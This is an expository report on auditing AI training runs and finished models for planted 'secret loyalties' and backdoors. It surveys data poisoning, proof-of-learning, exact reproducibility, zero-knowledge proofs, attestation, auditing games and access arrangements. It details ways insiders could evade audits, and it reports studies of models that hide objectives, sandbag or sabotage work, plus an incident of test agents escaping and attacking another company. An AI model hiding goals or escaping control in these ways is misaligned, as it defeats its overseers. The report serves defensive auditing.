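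Searching only a suspicious group of documents greatly reduces the reading needed if the poisoned documents are in that group. If all 250 are in a group of 1 million, reading about 11,900 documents from the group gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. One person could do that in five weeks. But an insider who knows how the auditor chooses the group will put the poisoned documents outside it, and the auditor learns nothing about those other documents by finding no poison in the group. The auditor should therefore keep the selection rules private, change them between audits, and read some documents at random as well.

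Access logs and approval tickets may provide the best leads. If an engineer changed 400 files at three in the morning without a ticket, the auditor can read all 400 in a day.

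## Proving that a training run happened as declared

A company's administrators may be able to falsify its logs, so computer scientists have looked for evidence that is harder to fake. Their methods rely on training being a computation. Someone with the same starting weights, data and code can repeat it, and the company can in principle prove that it ran the computation correctly.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

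All these methods rely on hash commitments. Before training starts, the company hashes its data, code and initial weights and gives the hashes to the auditor. The hashes don't reveal the files, but the company cannot later produce different files that have the same hashes.

For a large dataset, the company would use a Merkle tree. The company hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing one comma in one document changes the root. To show that a document belongs to the committed dataset, the company reveals it along with the hashes needed to recalculate the root. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, proving that one document belongs takes only 34 hashes.

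A commitment shows that a file existed by the time the auditor received its hash. The company has to commit to its dataset before training, or an insider could train on poisoned data and then hand over the hash of a clean dataset. It also has to commit to its checkpoints during training, because an insider could commit to clean data and still train on something else. The auditor should choose which parts of the run to check only after receiving these commitments, since an insider who knew the choice in advance could tamper with the others.

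### Checking a run from its checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for developers to prove that they trained a model if someone steals it and claims it as their own. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. To save computation, the verifier does this for only some of the intervals.

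Random variation in the hardware will make the two sets of weights differ slightly even if the developer is honest, so the verifier has to accept small differences. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the permitted difference should be larger than the hardware's variation but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

Jia and colleagues designed their method to catch someone who wants to avoid paying for training. But a company hiding a backdoor has already paid for the training and can afford to prepare a convincing false record. Researchers have since found ways to make false records pass, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to cheating as an unsolved problem. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how different data can produce almost the same changes to the weights.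 A verifier who accepts small differences might therefore accept a training segment with a few swapped examples.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a developer with far more resources who lies about the training data. Its "proof-of-training-data" starts with the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The developer has to calculate the seed from the hashes of all the training data, plus a short random number of its own. Changing any document then changes the order of all the data, which makes it very hard to start from a finished model and invent an innocent dataset that would have produced it.

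A model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. The verifier then measures the model's error on 1 per cent of the data around each checkpoint to check whether this improvement appears where it should according to the record. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the improvement will be missing. Choi and colleagues put the cost of these tests at 1.3 per cent of the cost of training. The verifier can also rerun any segment of the training that looks suspicious, for example because the weights moved unusually far.

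They tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public models with up to 1 billion. In one experiment, they secretly added 5 per cent computer code to the data for one segment. The memorisation test missed it, because a verifier cannot test for undisclosed data. But the weights had moved further than usual, and retraining the segment exposed the addition.

Choi and colleagues say that the method misses small additions of data, so it cannot yet detect a planted backdoor. This is a serious gap for detecting secret loyalties. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training starts.

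*PoTS* (2025) describes a later method in which an auditor checks the declared data and settings during training and could stop the run as soon as something goes wrong. Checking a step takes about a third as long as training it, so checking every step of a frontier run would still be very expensive. The reported attacks put triggers in up to 10 per cent of the training data, far more than an insider may need.

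### The odds of catching a false segment

Suppose a company records N segments of a run and m of them are false. If a verifier repeats k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about:

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

The table below assumes a run that cost $300 million, with 1,000 segments of equal cost.

| Segments repeated | Cost | Chance if 1 is false | Chance if 10 are false | Chance if 50 are false |
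| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $3 million | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | $15 million | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 200 | $60 million | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If a company lied about most of its data, nearly every segment would be false and a handful of checks would expose the lie. But an insider could put 250 poisoned documents into a single segment. Replacing a checkpoint also falsifies only one segment, because training can continue as declared from the new weights. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching one false segment, the verifier would have to repeat 950 of the 1,000 segments, at a cost of $285 million.

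These odds also hold only if the verifier recognises a false segment after repeating it. That is doubtful if the verifier accepts small differences, since one poisoned document among thousands may change the weights by less than hardware variation does. To detect such a change reliably, the verifier must be able to reproduce the training exactly.

### Repeating a run exactly

Computer chips round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits each sum into thousands of parts, and different types of GPU split it differently. Over many steps, the rounding errors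 grow until two runs that both followed the declared procedure have different weights and therefore unrelated hashes.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove most of the differences between GPUs' results by training at higher precision than the finished model needs and rounding after each operation. Occasionally, one GPU's result is just above a rounding boundary and another's is just below it, so the two round differently. The developer therefore logs the rounding direction whenever this could happen, and the auditor copies that direction when needed.

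Srivastava and colleagues trained an image model with 23 million weights and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million, and in both cases got identical weights on three types of GPU. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and repeating it took the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A dishonest developer could falsify some of the rounding choices, but these affect so few calculations that Srivastava and colleagues do not think anyone could use them to plant a chosen backdoor.

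If the auditor gets a different final hash, the two sides find where they diverged by first comparing their hashes from the middle of the run. If those match, they diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They then compare hashes from the middle of that half, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step, which a judge can then repeat.

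*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further, to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The judge then needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The paper's software makes every chip add numbers in the same order, so no log of rounding choices is needed. This slowed training by around 60 per cent for a language model with about 1 billion weights.

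Narrowing a dispute saves the judge work, but an honest party must first repeat the whole run to discover the dispute, which for a frontier model would mean paying for the training twice.

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since used exact repetition for a complete pretraining run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat part of the run on an ordinary computer and should get the same hashes. Donaghy and colleagues hope that volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run.

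Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the team repeated some earlier steps and confirmed that the hashes matched.

The training ran about five times slower than an optimised version of the same process. The team could train on only a tenth as much data as a comparable public model had used, and its model did worse on most of the reported tests. Frontier developers would hardly accept such a slowdown, but much of it comes from making the results identical on every kind of hardware, including Apple computers. If the auditor uses the same type of chip as the developer, exact repetition could add much less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight identical GPUs. According to the paper, one common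 way of dividing a large model among chips still has no efficient repeatable version.

Auditors can probably already afford to repeat small rounds of fine-tuning exactly. If run 31, the earlier fine-tuning example, cost a few thousand dollars, an auditor could repeat all 4,000 steps for a similar amount instead of checking a sample. This would be money well spent, because an insider can also afford to tamper with a run of that size. The company would have to use software that gives repeatable results from the start, and give the auditor access to the weights, data and code.

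### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The company expresses each training step as a set of equations that connect the committed data and old weights to the new weights. The auditor then tests these equations with random challenges. For example, instead of repeating a large matrix multiplication, the auditor checks the claimed result at a random point, and a false result has only a negligible chance of passing. Checking the proof takes seconds, but producing it takes the company an enormous amount of computing.

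Proving a training step has become fast for small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that does it in under a second for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion weights by covering only LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For one step on one example with the largest model, producing the proof took 249 seconds and the commitments took another 554. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

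Suppose run 31 used LoRA on a model of this size, and proving time rose in proportion to the number of examples. Proving the run on its 2 million examples would take about 446,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $900,000, far more than the training itself.

Proving a pretraining run is much less feasible. Existing methods prove every step, so the work grows with the length of the run (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Existing proofs also replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with a simpler kind, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model.

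Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could make proofs practical for pretraining. Before training, the company would commit to its data, model design and initial weights. At every training step, it would also commit to selected intermediate results, while a device belonging to the auditor hashed the traffic between the company's computers. Without this independent record, the company could commit to a consistent set of results from a run that never happened. After all the commitments were made, the auditor would pick steps at random. The company would repeat those steps and prove that the results matched both its commitments and the recorded traffic.

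They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, and that a working prototype would take about three years. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has measured the cost of the complete system. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest models. Because the auditor would check only a sample of steps, it would probably miss a single poisoned step.

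*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving a finished model's performance instead of its training. The company commits to the model, the auditor chooses test material, and the company proves how well the model did on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. This is a good way to check a claim about performance because the company cannot change the model after seeing the test. But a model with a backdoor could pass if the test did not include the trigger.

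### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the result. The auditor can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer, a check known as attestation. If the program also hashes every data file it loads and every checkpoint it saves, the protected environment can sign those hashes too. The auditor would then not have to rely on the company's administrators to log the right files. Similar hardware could also let auditors run checks on a company's secrets without seeing them directly.

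Data protection on AI chips has improved. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. The unprotected links are a serious weakness for training, which needs many GPUs to exchange data constantly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links.

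This protection adds little overhead when a company is only running a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that protects both the main processor and the GPU, attestation took about 1.2 seconds. Neither result shows how much overhead protection would add to a training run on thousands of chips.

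Companies with older chips could protect only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using the protected processor to store the model and recalculate a random sample of the GPU's work. This is much faster than training entirely inside that processor, but the sample can miss false steps when there are only one or two.

The greatest difficulty is that the company under audit may own the chips and can open them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that designers have traded some resistance to physical attacks for speed. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee. A junior engineer would struggle to extract a key, but a chief executive could assign a hardware team to do it. The auditor could reduce this risk by controlling access to the machines or by using a cloud provider that the company does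 not control.

A signature also shows only which program ran, so someone still has to check the program for hidden instructions to alter the weights. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed specifically to verify training to take six to ten years.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if the company could prove beyond doubt that the declared data, code and parent checkpoint produced run 31's final weights, the data could still contain 250 poisoned examples. If an insider added them before the two reviewers approved the dataset, the proof would confirm that the company trained on them. Donaghy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an audit can show which data shaped their own model but cannot remove any biases.

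The proof would still help investigators if the model later behaved strangely. They would know which files to search, and the insider could not substitute a clean dataset without changing the hash. The risk of being caught might deter an employee who expected to stay at the company, but probably not one who expected to have seized power by then.

The company would need separate proofs for the parent model (Cedar-Base), the model that wrote some of the data (Cedar-Chat), and the earlier models used to make them. Otherwise, it could carry out the fine-tuning run exactly as declared on a model that already had a secret loyalty.

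Even a complete chain of proofs cannot show that the company did no other training. The auditor would still have to compare the hash of the weights in use with that of the final checkpoint, in case the company had released a different model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified run, which would show that none of them came from a hidden run. But a secretly loyal model could be used only inside the company, where this comparison would miss it. Finding it would depend on accounting for the company's computing power, and that accounting can easily miss a small round of fine-tuning.

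## What testing the model adds to checking the process

Tampering that does not show up in the records and proofs still changes the weights. Outsiders might therefore do better to search the finished model for hidden goals instead of checking the process, since that search would not depend on the company's logs.

### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the weights, read the activations (the numbers the model calculates between prompt and answer), and train the model further to see what changes. Grey-box access is in between, and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word. None of these covers the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts that under "outside-the-box" access,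 along with the code, the documentation and the company's own test results.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading models had little more than black-box access. They argued that this was not enough, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and prompting is unreliable for finding backdoors. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

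*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system itself, lets auditors easily repeat their queries, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, but neither measured how much each extra kind of access helps auditors find a goal that someone has deliberately hidden.

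### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams examine a language model with a secret objective. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and the teams had to find the single objective behind them. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to ordinary customer access did not. Because the teams' access differed in both weights and data, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

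Later experiments with AI auditors suggest that the data mattered a great deal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an AI agent that could question the same model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It won the game 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when many agents pooled their findings. The keys to winning were searching the data and interpretability, meaning tools that try to explain what a model's internal numbers represent. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explained that the earlier interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data behind it. White-box access was therefore useful there largely because it helped the auditor find evidence about the training process.

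Access to a model's internals helped less when auditors had no training data to search. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, one of them a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator then examined each model and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right.

Ordinary conversation succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best black-box tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. No white-box tool did as well. One meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the model often reported faults it didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

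These results qualify the case for deeper access, because an auditor may get the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one case, evidence from the model's internals pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, since the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

All these auditors knew that the model had something to hide. A real auditor wouldn't know this, and could wrongly accuse an honest company. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested for such mistakes with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could use prompts and probes, which are small programs trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged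 all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. The team that prepared the models had given the harmless ones distracting habits, so ordinary models would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported a better result. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the three models to conceal their sabotage, and an insider planting a secret loyalty would surely train the model to hide it.

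Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident. This matters less for secret loyalties, because they are also planted. But an insider at a frontier company could plant a loyalty more carefully than researchers on a small budget, and in a much larger model than the main ones in *AuditBench*, which have 70 billion weights.

### The secret-loyalty experiment

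*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, May 2026) is the most direct test of the threat. It examined models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights that secretly favoured one politician. If a user held extreme views that could benefit that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It did so in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to trigger the loyalty and almost never in the others.

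Lamerton and Roger used five black-box methods. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of its private reasoning, had it continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and let it write the user's side of a conversation. They repeated this with auditors who knew progressively more, collecting 30 answers for each method and model.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
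| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the situation that triggers this one | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician it serves | 0–17%, depending on method and model |
| 5 | The trigger and the politician | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

The 17 per cent came from questioning the 7-billion model directly, which produced 5 revealing answers out of 30. An auditor who already suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have found something. For the 32-billion model, the best method was having it continue plain text, which reached 13 per cent. In three further 7-billion models, for which Lamerton and Roger had diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, no method exceeded about 3 per cent.

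Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, never triggered the loyalty at the first three levels. At level 5, it did so in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the untampered version of the smallest model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of conversations, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison. The obvious candidate is the parent checkpoint, which an auditor of the process would already have identified.

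An auditor could in principle test every plausible pair of beneficiary and trigger, though Lamerton and Roger think a broad search would take too much computing. With 200 possible beneficiaries and 500 triggers, running 20 conversations per pair would take 2 million conversations. At $1 each, the search would cost $2 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Getting the right trigger onto the list would be harder.

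Checking the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. This fell to 3 of 5 when 6.25 per cent of the data was poisoned, and to 1 of 3 at 3.125 per cent. Top-rated conversations were therefore well worth investigating, but the first sample should have contained 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave more than half of them a lower rating.

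The loyalty also needed the full training file of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. If an insider hid 60,000 such conversations among 2 million fine-tuning examples, a person reading 100 examples at random would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. With 250 poisoned examples, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Data checks may therefore work better against a complex loyalty than against a simple backdoor, unless attackers learn to use fewer examples or ones that look harmless.

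### Trading access for questions and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors deep access, so Goyal and colleagues studied whether auditors could make up for it in other ways. They use ℓ for the level of access to the model, from its final answer only (ℓ = 0) to all its internal layers. The number of queries is n, and p is the size of the program that the auditor trains to detect a problem. (They call the queries "data", but do not mean training data.) For each combination, they recorded the best score that any of their detection programs achieved, P(ℓ, n, p). Suppose that:

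P(ℓ₁, n₁, p) = P(ℓ₂, n₂, p), where ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ and n₁ > n₂

The first auditor has less access but does equally well by asking more questions.

How well extra queries and computing power make up for limited access to a model depends on the task. They helped more than access did in measuring whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently. Access mattered most in detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, lie detectors with 3,000 conversations and no view of the internals averaged 0.90, while those with only 100 conversations and one internal layer averaged 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the score was 0.98, and further layers added very little.

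White-box detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones, and for some kinds of lie extra access lowered the score. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would probably face the same problem, because nobody has examples of real secret loyalties to train a detector on. Goyal and colleagues did not test for hidden goals and leave access to training data for future work.

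Their third task concerned a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answer could do no better than guess, however many queries they made. The experiment used tiny classifiers, but a company that runs the model on the auditor's behalf could cheat in a similar way by substituting a harmless model. To rule this out, the auditor would have to confirm the hash of the weights that produced the answers.

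### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Process evidence can give auditors the knowledge they lacked in the secret-loyalty experiment. If they learn from access logs that an executive ordered an unscheduled round of fine-tuning, they can question the model about that executive. This is like moving from level 2 to level 4.

Such evidence also affects how seriously to take a positive test result, which means much more when the records are already suspicious. Suppose a test catches 58 per cent of tampered models, the best rate in *AuditBench*, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of untampered ones. If 10 models in 1,000 are tampered with, the test flags about 6 of them and 99 untampered ones. But suppose the auditor tests only models with unexplained training runs, and a quarter of these are tampered with. For every 1,000 models tested, the test then flags 145 tampered ones and 75 untampered ones.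 Apart from the 58 per cent, these figures are invented for illustration.

Testing the model is most useful when the records are in order but the model is still corrupt. This can happen when poisoned web text passes the declared filter, or when the model inherits a loyalty from an older model. Banerjee and Aarne describe data auditing and model auditing as complementary, and consider both significantly underdeveloped.

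### Could better interpretability replace process evidence?

The strongest evidence for this possibility comes from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. One part turns an activation into a description in ordinary language, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains both parts together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which rewards descriptions that capture what the activation contained.

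AI auditors with this tool found the hidden motive in the Marks game 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing any training data. Auditors without the tool found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic argues that this matters because the data responsible for a hidden motive may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific data responsible at all. The data would be extremely rare if, for example, someone planted a secret loyalty with a few hundred documents. If such tools became reliable, an outsider could find the loyalty even if the company had falsified every record.

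These descriptions are not yet reliable, and Anthropic warns that they sometimes include invented details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true accounts of an activation with fluent versions containing one to four false claims. A monitor preferred the true account in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims and improved performance on auditing tasks, but found that prolonged training can make some results worse.

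These tools may improve quickly, but a dormant loyalty might not appear in the activations an auditor examines. Checking every activation would take a lot of compute, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens about each one, and Anthropic considers it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript. An auditor who found a loyalty would still need the training records to work out who planted it and which other models had inherited it.

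## Giving auditors access without exposing secrets

To check how a company trained a model, an auditor needs the training data, code, settings and logs, which include some of the company's most valuable secrets. Companies have several reasons to refuse access, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

### Why companies refuse access

The most obvious reason for labs to limit auditors' access is to protect trade secrets. A rival could copy a good data mixture (the proportions of web text, code and other material) or a reinforcement-learning method without paying for the experiments behind it. A data mixture fits on one page, and a specialist who sees the learning rate can remember it, so searching auditors when they leave won't prevent leaks.

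Weights are much harder to carry away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends slowing the connections that outside evaluators use. At 10 kilobytes a second, a connection can still send several pages of text every second, but copying a trillion weights would take more than six years. Even an honest auditor adds some risk of theft, because they might fall for a phishing email or store login details carelessly, two of the dangers the paper lists.

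Companies can't freely share training data that contains personal information or comes from a supplier whose licence forbids passing it on. They often remove names before showing such data to outsiders, but this could defeat a search for secret loyalties, because the beneficiary's name may be the best clue.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, a company that shows an outsider its lawyers' confidential advice usually loses the right to keep that advice from a court. The underlying facts have no such protection, so the auditor can usually work from the training log without seeing the lawyers' memo about it. Companies also fear that the auditor's findings will become evidence. That fear is harder to remove, because a court can order the auditor to hand over the findings despite a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who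 act in good faith, but they don't want it to free companies from liability.

National security can rule out some auditors. A developer with military customers may hold classified data, and export rules can limit what foreign nationals may see. Tlaie and Farrell expect governments to fear espionage and resist letting foreign inspectors in. Reviews may already be dividing by country. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, raising fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

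Finally, an auditor may later work for a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations over "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that these evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

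Both measures have drawbacks. Limiting each auditor to a single company would strain an already small pool of competent auditors and leave each one with nothing to compare that company with. An observer may discourage staff from speaking freely in interviews, and would learn which files the auditor finds suspicious. If the suspect is an executive, that information could easily reach them. It would be safer to record the sessions and have an independent party keep the recordings, for use only if someone suspects a leak.

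### Ways to inspect secret records

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What leaves the building | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-premises review with limited notes | Original records | Notes that the company has checked | The auditor can't easily recheck a record later |
| Secure room with company-controlled machines | Original records, sometimes including weights | Results that the company has approved | A suspect may control the machines |
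| Staged access | The least sensitive records first, then more if needed | Very little at first | Delay, and warning to an insider |
| Queries that the company runs while the auditor watches | Counts and matching records | Usually only counts | The auditor can't explore freely |
| Secure hardware | The result of an agreed program | That result | The program finds only what its authors thought to look for |
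| Cleared government staff | Potentially everything, including classified data | Government files | Less public scrutiny |
| Confidential annex | Whatever the access terms allow | Full findings, for a few named readers | The public can't check the evidence |

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work because the company keeps full control over access to its weights and data. The best-documented recent example is an incident investigation rather than a training audit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

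The visiting researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. As Goyal and colleagues note, the visitors had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI also selected the data. It first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' actions, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the visitors pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 records from a simpler and broader search.

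To find out how much their data was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from a message board the agents used and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. If a company won't let auditors of training browse its systems, they could use the same method, picking checkpoints or periods of chip activity at random and asking for the records behind them.

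Limits on notes can leave an auditor without the working papers it needs to support its conclusion. If the company won't let copies leave, the auditor could keep a hash of each document while the company keeps the document itself. Anyone reviewing the audit years later could then confirm that the company had produced the same documents the auditor saw. But hashes can reveal very short secrets. If a file contains only a learning rate, someone with its hash can try every plausible rate until one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it.

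*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly if the tests depend on secret techniques or on infrastructure the company can't share securely. Auditors working on the company's machines would solve this, but someone who had tampered with the training might also tamper with the machines. The auditor could instead bring its own computer, let the company inspect it, and leave its disks behind afterwards.

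Staged access suits an audit of the training process because the first checks require access to few secrets. The auditor can compare hashes and approval dates without reading any data, and ask to see a file only if something doesn't match. But each request shows the company what the auditor suspects, and an insider could destroy evidence before the next stage. If the company handed over hashes of all the records at the start, the auditor would be able to detect this.

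Companies and auditors could also bargain over the trade-offs that Goyal and colleagues measured, but extra queries to the model can't replace training records.

When the company runs the queries, the auditor might write a search for training examples that mention the company's directors, then watch an employee run it. The employee could secretly search a cleaned-up copy of the training data, so the search program should also hash the data it searches and compare the result with the declared hash.

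Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could analyse or summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. METR's team relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read the agents' records and could not rule out that the model had misled them, so an audit for secret loyalties should use another developer's model, run on the lab's premises.

With secure hardware, the company and the auditor agree on a program for the protected chip to run. The program might output only whether all 2 million examples match the manifest. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, could in principle do the same without special chips. Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for large language models, but comparing two lists of hashes is a much smaller calculation than running a model.

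Differential privacy, another of their suggestions, fits this kind of audit poorly. It adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in the data, and the same noise would hide a single poisoned example from an auditor.

Government staff with security clearance can look at classified data, and they don't sell their services to rival companies. But they may come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

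Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict between access and secrecy. Under some agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a country may cover sensitive equipment if inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear material. Tlaie and Farrell point out that AI has no comparable international authority. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and test the samples in their own laboratories, whereas a secret round of fine-tuning leaves hardly any physical evidence.

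### The secrets in one fine-tuning run

Run 31, the earlier example in which a company fine-tunes its Cedar model to answer tax questions, would involve nearly all these obstacles.

| Record | Why it is sensitive | Suitable arrangement | What the auditor takes away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent checkpoint and output | Someone could steal the weights | The auditor's program hashes them on a machine with no outside connection | Hashes |
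| 1,400,000 examples from a contractor | Taxpayers' details and licence terms | The auditor reads a sample in a secure room, and the company searches the rest under observation | Counts, and hashes of suspicious examples |
| 600,000 examples from Cedar-Chat | A rival could train a model on them to imitate Cedar-Chat | Same as for the contractor's examples | Counts, and hashes of suspicious examples |
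| Code and settings | They reveal the training method | A program compares the declared and logged versions, and one specialist reads the code on site | Whether they match, and any concerns about the code |
| Approvals and access logs | Staff names, and details that could help a hacker | The company replaces names with codes, and the auditor checks identities on site | Coded copies |
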